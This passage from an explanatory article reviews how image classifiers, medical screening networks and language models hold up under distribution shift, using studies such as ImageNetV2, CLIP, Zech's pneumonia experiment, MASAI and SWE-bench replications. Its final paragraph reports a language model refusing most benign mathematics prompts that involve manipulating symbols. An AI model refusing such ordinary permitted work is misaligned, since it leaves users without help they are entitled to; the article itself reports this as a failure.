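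The relation was also irregular when they added Gaussian noise (independent random changes to every pixel) to CIFAR-10 pictures. In their mathematical model of this case, the result depends on whether the shift changes how features vary together, not only on how hard the pictures become.

Plotted against ImageNet accuracy, accuracy on ImageNet-A follows a bent curve instead of a straight line, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet is associated with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

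The relation can even reverse. In the earlier example of polar bears and brown bears, the classifier that used the snow did better than the one that used the fur on the original pictures, but much worse in the zoo.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabelled training data can have the same effect. To fit wrong labels, a model has to use nuisance features, which are unrelated to the true class. These may do little harm on familiar data but cause errors once a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting error for simple linear classifiers. ImageNet also has many wrong labels, yet models that are more accurate on it still tend to be more accurate on new images, so wrong labels alone are not enough to reverse the relation.

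### CLIP and a ResNet of equal accuracy

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, departed furthest from the line. During training, it learned to match each of 400 million pictures to the correct text among 32,768 snippets. In zero-shot use, it matches a picture to descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures.

OpenAI's researchers compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

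| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

These models look equal on ImageNet scores alone. The 2019 line for ImageNetV2 predicts $1.11 \times 76.2 - 20.2 = 64.4\%$, which is almost exactly the ResNet's score. CLIP scores 5.7 points above that prediction, and this margin is its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. It is more than twice the best value Taori and colleagues report for a highly accurate network on this kind of test. The difference on ImageNet-A exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because that set consists of images misclassified by a network closely related to ResNet-101.

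*CLIP*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, suggested that earlier classifiers had in effect "cheated", like a student who prepares for an exam only with past papers. To test this, the researchers kept CLIP's features fixed and trained a new final layer on ImageNet's labelled pictures. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy on seven other test sets fell by about one point. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, barely changed on two sets of video frames, and fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on the sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

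The extra training greatly raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, but the gain carried over only to ImageNetV2, a replication of ImageNet, and to almost no other test set. CLIP probably learned features peculiar to ImageNet's pictures and labels, many of which ImageNetV2 shares. OpenAI's researchers said they could not yet tell whether spurious cues of this kind were the cause.

Most of CLIP's advantage over the line disappeared as well. On ImageNetV2 the adapted model scores 75.9%, while the line, extended slightly beyond the models it was fitted to, predicts 74.6%. Effective robustness fell from 5.7 points to 1.3, although accuracy went up. On the other sets, the adapted model is still far more accurate than the ResNet, but it has mainly lost its advantage over what would be expected of a network with 85% accuracy on ImageNet. This advantage shrank gradually as OpenAI's researchers used more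 labelled pictures per class. A study led by Anders Andreassen, also from 2021, found the same steady decline during fine-tuning, when researchers continue to train all of a network's parameters on the new data.

### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet network in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, their variety, the use of text in training, the use of text in classifying, and the contrastive objective, which rewards a model for matching things that belong together.

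To isolate the effect of text, researchers needed pictures with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained one network on these pictures with the captions, as in CLIP, and another with the class labels. Both fell roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet models. Starting the caption network with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

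Their next experiment kept the varied pictures and removed most of the language. The pictures were 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP-style training was known to give robust models. The team first trained a network on the pictures alone, teaching it to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph. For the labels, they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the 1.7 million photographs that matched exactly one. The resulting classifier used no language model, yet it came close to CLIP trained on the same collection:

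| Training on 15 million Flickr photographs | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures first, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The other possible causes explained little of CLIP's robustness. Changing the wording of the descriptions affected robustness no more than mixing in random guesses did, and contrastive training on ImageNet's own pictures gave little or no advantage. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of training pictures because models trained on random subsets of a training set fall on the same line. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training pictures, and that text matters because it makes such pictures easy to collect.

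The captioning experiment is persuasive because it changes only the kind of label. It is less certain that the finding extends to OpenAI's model, CLIP. The networks in these experiments scored below 50% on ImageNet, compared with CLIP's 76%, and CLIP's training set was 27 times the size of their largest one. Experiments with smaller versions of ImageNet also can't test for effects that appear only with hundreds of millions of pictures, a limitation that Taori and colleagues acknowledged.

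"Varied" training data may also just mean data that includes pictures much like those in the test sets. If CLIP has trained on thousands of pencil drawings of dogs, ImageNet-Sketch doesn't test it on unfamiliar data. Exact copies don't explain CLIP's success. OpenAI's researchers searched 35 test sets for copies of training images and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 of a point. They found none in ObjectNet, which appeared after they had collected the training data.

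Close resemblance between training and test pictures is harder to rule out as an explanation. In 2023 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues took LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and removed the pictures that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's training pictures do. CLIP models trained on the rest were less accurate on some tests but remained accurate overall. In a 2024 follow-up, the group separated photographs from drawings and other renditions and found that much of CLIP's accuracy on a style depends on training on that style. Resemblance therefore seems to explain a good part of CLIP's accuracy on sketches and renditions, and less of its accuracy on photographs.

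*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models are more robust than comparable ImageNet models on natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests. This result is easier to explain if CLIP is robust to the kinds of variation in its training pictures than if its robustness comes from a better understanding of objects, which should have helped on the other tests too.

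### From ImageNet to other tasks

Most people who use an ImageNet network don't need its 1,000 classes. They fine-tune the trained network on their own pictures, such as photos of diseased leaves. This is called transfer learning. Unlike in the tests so far, the classes change and the network gets new training data.

In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues at Google compared 16 ImageNet networks on 12 other collections, including pictures of food, birds and cars. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better on these collections too, and the relation was roughly linear. But Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* that all 12 collections came from the web, mostly through keyword searches. They repeated the comparison with 19 networks on six sets of pictures that specialists had gathered for a practical purpose.

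Across the full range, from AlexNet (57%) to ConvNeXt (83%), networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the tasks. Among networks above 70%, this relation mostly disappeared. The slope in the table is the number of points gained on a task per additional point on ImageNet, with each task's measure rescaled to 0–100.

| Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 0.29 |
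| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Land use in satellite pictures | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A gain of ten points on ImageNet thus went with a gain of about three points on the protein task and a tenth of a point on eye disease. A flat line can mean that a task is nearly solved, which probably explains the satellite pictures, on which most networks score around 99%. It doesn't explain eye disease, where further improvement was possible. With more data, larger pictures and more random changes in training, the team's ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet both scored 0.896 on the competition's final test, and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. An Inception-ResNet in the winning entry reached 0.927. That improvement came from how the winners trained an older network, not from a design with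 a higher ImageNet score.

The ranking of models can also reverse when researchers train them from scratch. Tuggener and colleagues (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, tested 500 randomly chosen network designs. Designs with low error on ImageNet also had low error on pictures of insects, but they tended to have high error on a dataset called Powerline. According to Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, the rankings matched ImageNet's more closely when Tuggener and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet.

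### ImageNot

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have ended up with the same network designs if ImageNet had contained entirely different pictures. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures in each, that differs from ImageNet in almost everything else. They excluded ImageNet's classes and chose arbitrary others, such as "cleats" and "batter". A text-only language model selected the pictures from LAION by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong.

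They trained nine well-known designs from scratch on this set, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), with the same budget for adjusting the training settings of each. The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Absolute accuracies were much lower, ranging from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the proportions agreed:

$$\frac{85}{57} \approx 1.49 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{60}{40} = 1.50.$$

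The gain from the weakest design to the best shrank from 28 points to 20, so whether gains carry over depends on how one measures them. Salaudeen and Hardt's claim is about proportional gains.

In a related experiment, described in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt selected LAION pictures for ImageNet's classes by their captions alone. Networks trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on these pictures. They attribute this to ImageNet's workers having looked at the pictures and so favoured stereotypical ones, while selection by caption lets in more variety. Together, the two studies suggest that ImageNet was useful for identifying designs that learn well from a large collection of web pictures, but was a poor guide to how accurate a trained network would be on pictures that other people selected.

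ImageNot doesn't contradict the results on practical tasks. Its nine designs span a decade and include most of the major advances, while the flat lines in the table appear only among networks above 70%. ImageNot also has a million training pictures from the web, whereas each practical task has fewer than 50,000 from a specialised source.

### Small leads and other qualities

Most new methods improve on ImageNet's record by a point or less, and the evidence on rankings is weakest for margins that small. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 self-supervised learning methods, in which a network first trains on pictures without labels. All 12 used the same ResNet-50 design and learned ImageNet's classes only in a final layer. The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent for four of them.

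| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2 | 59.6 | 20.2 | 21.6 |

DINO leads MoCo by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by 0.3 on ImageNetV2, a replication of ImageNet with 10,000 pictures, where a gap that small could be due to chance. On renditions and sketches, MoCo leads by 5.5 and 6.9 points, and DINO falls from first of the 12 models to seventh and eighth. The top three models keep their order on ImageNetV2 but not when the style of the pictures changes. The order of vision-language models also changes from one dataset to the next, and *LOVM* (2023), a benchmark for choosing among them, shows that a ranking by ImageNet accuracy misses these changes.

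Users may also care about qualities other than accuracy. In a 2025 paper, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues measured nine of them on 326 models. One was calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. More training data improved nearly all of the qualities. Self-supervised training followed by fine-tuning of the whole network improved most of them but made calibration worse. Adversarial training made models more robust to attacks but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

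Their robustness scores divide accuracy on altered or unfamiliar pictures by accuracy on ImageNet, and this ratio tends to rise with general accuracy. In the example with difficulty and skill, the ratio is 0.86 for the classifier with 80% accuracy and 0.91 for the one with 90%, although neither is more robust than the line predicts. Part of the robustness that the study attributes to larger training sets may therefore just reflect higher general accuracy.

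## Vision systems in hospitals, wildlife surveys and other real use

Hospitals and wildlife surveys mostly use specialised systems that answer a narrower question than which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a picture belongs to, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Developers made many of these systems by fine-tuning ImageNet networks on medical or wildlife pictures. Their mistakes differ from those on ImageNet, and ImageNet accuracy is a weak guide to them, since gains on it hardly carried over to several practical datasets. But developers usually test these systems as researchers test ImageNet networks, on held-out pictures from the same source as the training data, so a high score leaves the same doubt about how well they work on pictures from elsewhere.

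### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They fine-tuned a neural network trained on ImageNet, using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, although this removes detail that a radiologist would want.

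The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
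| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai did worse at the other hospital than at their own. Their scores in Indiana were not significantly lower, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those scores are uncertain by about 0.08 either way.

The 0.931 in the last row is the highest score and the most misleading. The same network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. It did so much better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. In the mixed test set, about 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its AUC is the average of those two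 shares:

$$\frac{0.92 + 0.80}{2} = 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues tested this rule and measured 0.861.

A network can use the rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right on 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left and right, but the marker wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network could also separate X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two places used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images afterwards.

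These results show that the information was available, but they don't show whether the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the rates at the two hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals, mixed | AUC in Indiana |
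|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal rates of the disease, knowing which hospital an image came from didn't help predict the disease, and the network did equally well on the mixed test and in Indiana. As the difference in rates grew, the network scored better on the mixed test but not in Indiana. There were too few Indiana cases to be sure whether scores there fell. But the gap clearly widened, and the difference in rates caused it, because the researchers changed nothing else.

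### COVID-19 and X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays in their training data came from different collections, so a network could predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the collections, medical or not.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system using 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and more than 100,000 negative ones from the NIH. The network, again trained on ImageNet first, did well on held-out X-rays from these collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks trained on the Spanish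 data and tested on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

The team then edited X-rays to find out which cues the network relied on. They swapped the left-right markers between one COVID-positive image and one negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the odds, because shoulders tended to appear there in the positive collection.

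The networks made some use of the lungs. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another program to make negative X-rays look positive, it clouded the lungs and changed markers and borders. They estimate that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut if the same cue works there too. Patient position, for example, differed between positive and negative X-rays in both of their datasets, so even the score in Valencia may have been too high.

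These networks harmed few patients, if any. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science, DeGrave called their clinical use "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed one of the networks, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

Performance can also fall on new patients from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on its first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set, collected over a period that ended almost a year later.

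### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and a photograph of the back of the eye can reveal the damage early enough for treatment. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses there took the photographs and sent them to a specialist, and the results could take ten weeks to come back. Google had developed a network that could produce a result in less than ten minutes.

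Google's researchers first tested their network for grading diabetic retinopathy on pictures from Thailand's screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports that the network found 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while human graders found 74%. The network correctly cleared 96% of healthy cases, and the graders 98%. All 25,326 pictures in the test were clear enough to grade.

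For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a network to screen photographs of patients' eyes for disease. Some nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The developers had set the system to reject unclear pictures rather than risk a wrong answer, and it rejected more than a fifth of them, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

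These were mostly workflow failures, such as rejected pictures and slow connections, rather than recognition errors. But the rejections are related to recognition, because the reject rule exists to keep the network from grading blurred or dark pictures, on which it is less reliable. The rule therefore replaces possible misdiagnoses with extra journeys for patients. The earlier test could not reveal this problem because it contained no ungradable pictures. The project's lead researcher explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) that the team responded by having eye specialists review rejected pictures with the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

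A network that screened Thai patients for diabetic retinopathy was usually right when it gave an answer. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. Regional specialists checked every picture as a safeguard, and a separate panel of retina specialists determined the correct diagnoses. The network detected 91.4% of the sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other cases. This is one of the few studies to compare a network with people on the same pictures under working conditions. It excluded patients whose eyes the staff could not photograph, so it provides little evidence about the hardest cases.

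The same system has a longer record in India, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) took random samples of pictures about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023 and had three American eye doctors grade each one. In 4,537 pictures from 45 sites, the network detected 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly rated 96.4% of the rest as not severe. It rated four severe cases as moderate, but moderate cases are also referred, so every patient with severe disease in the sample was sent to a doctor. The sample had only 146 such patients, so the true rate of missed referrals for severe cases could still be as high as about 2%.

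The network rejected 20.9% of these pictures, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, while the doctors found 13.1% ungradable. Rejections were twice as common for people over 60 as for younger people. The problem persisted after years of use. To reduce its effects, staff in the Indian programme took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if none was clear enough. The accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because Brant and colleagues kept only pictures on which all three doctors reached agreement. Several of the researchers also worked for Google or Verily, the companies behind the system.

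Another product in the same field failed at recognition itself. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a network developed on photographs that experts took in hospitals with fixed cameras, after widening the patients' pupils. In India, field workers went from house to house with a handheld camera and did not widen the pupils. On these photographs, the network correctly identified only 62.7% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 29.6% of the eyes it flagged needed one. Better scheduling or faster internet would not have corrected the false alarms. The network may have classed some of the eyes it missed as ungradable, and a cautious programme would refer those too.

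### Camera traps

Ecologists count animals with camera traps, which take a picture when something moves in front of them. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures have nearly the same background. If a training set contains many coyotes from one camera and few from another, a classifier can use the rocks and bushes to help predict the animal.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona tested neural networks on pictures from 20 camera traps. The networks did very well at the locations that had supplied their training pictures and poorly at new ones. Performance dropped more for networks that had to name the species than for those that only had to find the animal. This is a serious limitation for wildlife surveys, because ecologists keep moving cameras to places where nobody has labelled any pictures.

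WILDS, a collection of datasets released by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues in 2021, made such tests routine. Its test data differ from its training data in ways that occur in practice, such as new camera locations, new hospitals and later years of satellite pictures. Models trained with standard methods were clearly less accurate on the shifted data in every dataset, and methods designed to prevent this drop did not eliminate it. The wildlife, tumour and satellite datasets in Miller and colleagues' comparison come from WILDS.

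Vision-language models need no training at particular camera sites, so they might avoid the problem. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, 2026) tested four small ones that could run offline on a computer attached to a camera, along with BioCLIP, a specialist model trained on pictures of living things. All the models chose from the same list of 96 species. The test used clean pictures from iNaturalist and camera-trap images from six collections.

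| Model | Clean pictures | Camera traps | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2% | 22.8% | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7% | 25.2% | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5% | 34.2% | 22.3 |
| Gemma3 4B | 30.5% | 18.2% | 12.3 |
| BioCLIP | 89.0% | 71.0% | 18.0 |

BioCLIP was by far the most accurate model despite being much smaller than the others, which suggests that specialised training data matters more here than size. Zhou and colleagues note that it lost about as many points as the best vision-language model, and attribute the loss to blur, darkness and animals only partly in the frame. The models also became less accurate at identifying the animal's broader family, as one would expect if the animals were hard to see.

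Whether BioCLIP's performance holds up better on camera-trap images than that of vision-language models depends on the measure. BioCLIP kept 80% of its clean-image accuracy, while the best vision-language model kept about 60%. But BioCLIP's error rate nearly tripled, from 11% to 29%. Part of the difference is also unrelated to vision. BioCLIP always chooses a name from the list, but the smallest Qwen model gave no usable answer to almost half of the camera-trap questions, and these counted as errors.

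Zhou and colleagues did not test the much larger models that run in data centres, so their results don't extend to those models. The results also don't show how much accuracy an ecologist would lose on the same pictures. It may be impossible for anyone to identify an animal when only its tail is visible at the edge of a dark frame.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Some of the best evidence that a vision system can help in routine care comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned women to either this standard procedure or one supported by AI, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with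 a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

Random assignment provides the comparison that most other studies of vision systems lack. The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), concern interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The figures in the table cover almost 106,000 women and come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

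| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial met its goal of showing that this support did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers. It did not show that AI support reduced them, because the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups, 0.65 to 1.18, includes 1.

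Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, or $6.4/(6.4+1.55) \approx 80.5\%$ in the AI group. That group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared between rounds. Some were probably dangerous cancers found early, and others may never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, so the AI group's higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

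### Local tests, limits on use and human review

The more successful programmes were developed differently from the COVID-19 networks. Google trained its eye network on more than 130,000 pictures, including some from three Indian hospitals, and tested it on Thai pictures before installing it in Thai clinics. The COVID-19 datasets had only hundreds of positive X-rays, which researchers took from wherever they could find them.

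Local tests can continue after installation. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial run at 12 screening sites in London, in which the software's output did not affect care. The researchers monitored the mammograms for distribution shift and adjusted the score at which the software recommends calling a woman back. In the study of software versions, a newer release of the program used in MASAI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older release. Updates therefore need checking too, since MASAI's results strictly apply only to the older release.

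Successful programmes also limited what a system could decide. In India, the referral threshold was low enough that an error of one grade did no harm to a patient with severe disease. The drawback was that about half of the patients the network rated as severe did not have severe disease. In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram. For camera traps, Zhou and colleagues recommend giving a vision-language model a list of local species, because without one, 6 to 10% of the answers named species that don't exist.

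Human review doesn't prevent every error. Sánchez cites experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Review is also not always necessary, as with IDx-DR, a system for diabetic eye disease that gives its result without a specialist. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients, and US regulators approved it in 2018. These programmes differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which precaution mattered most.

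### What individual cases can establish

A single well-studied failure can prove that a problem occurs and sometimes explain it, as Zech and colleagues' experiment with pneumonia rates does, but it can't show how common the problem is. That would require listing all the systems in use and checking each one, or a random sample, and no such survey is available for the fields covered here. Failures may be published more readily than uneventful use, because a network that reads hospital markers makes a more interesting paper than one that works as expected. Companies have the opposite incentive when they evaluate their own products, and the two biases don't necessarily cancel out.

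According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, most evidence on AI eye screening is about diagnostic accuracy rather than whether patients fare better.

Most reports also don't compare the models with people on the same shifted pictures. Google's network detected 97% of referable cases in the first Thai test and 91.4% of sight-threatening cases in the clinics. These are different categories, so the figures don't establish a decline caused by working conditions, though they could easily be read that way. Regional specialists detected 84.8% of the sight-threatening cases in the clinics, so the pictures were hard for people too. No human figure is available for the pneumonia networks, the COVID-19 networks or the camera-trap models.

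*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* compares a neural network with seven radiologists. On X-rays from the same source as its training data, the network had an AUC of 0.925 and was right on 77.0% of a test set, while the radiologists averaged 52.4%. On X-rays from two other sources, its AUC fell to 0.839 and 0.798. The published comparison with radiologists covers only the first source, so it can't show whether they would have kept their accuracy on the other two, as the trained people did on ImageNetV2.

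## The same tests applied to language models

Developers train language models to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Companies announce each new model with its scores on benchmarks such as exam questions or programming problems, much as vision researchers quoted ImageNet accuracy. Researchers have tested these scores with most of the checks used in computer vision, from new test sets to trials in daily work.

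Several of the checks concern SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023. According to *SWE-at-Scale*, a 2026 paper on generating such tasks, SWE-bench pairs 2,294 problem reports from open-source projects with the projects' code. The model must write a fix, called a patch. A program then runs the tests that came with the original human fix, and the model passes only if every test succeeds. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

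### Fresh test questions

The closest equivalent of ImageNetV2 is GSM1k. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, then a standard test of reasoning. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but the strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. By contrast, every network lost accuracy on ImageNetV2. Models that lost more on GSM1k also tended to be better at reproducing the text of GSM8K, a sign that their training data contained test questions or answers, which is called contamination.

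Newer replications mostly use programming tasks. SWE-rebench automatically collects recent problem reports from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that researchers can test a model on problems that appeared after its release. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36% of 60 tasks in Python and 15% of 60 tasks in Go, when the record on SWE-bench Verified was about 81%. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with the same software on old and new tasks. It solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 tasks from March 2026.

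These gaps are much larger than those on ImageNetV2, but neither comparison matched the old and new tasks for difficulty. Engineers had screened SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions and fair tests, while automatic collection can let in vaguer or harder problems. Recht and colleagues tried to match difficulty, yet a small bias in their method still seems to have lowered the networks' scores by about 8 points. The coding results therefore can't show how much of the older scores came from familiarity. They also can't show whether rankings carry over, because the seven models with published Go results all solved between 9% and 17% of the tasks, and each figure is uncertain by 6 to 9 points either way.

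### Altered questions

GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. In one version, they also added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Adding one such remark cut language models' accuracy by up to 65%, much as misleading backgrounds had reduced the accuracy of image classifiers.

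Later models are less affected by distracting context. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that such context made accuracy collapse only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and not for the newer o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of mathematics problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost far more. When the text ran vertically, accuracy fell to 65% for Gemini and to nearly 1% for Qwen3, an open-weight model. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% on average, mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Those refusals are failures for a user, but they are poor evidence of how well the model does mathematics.

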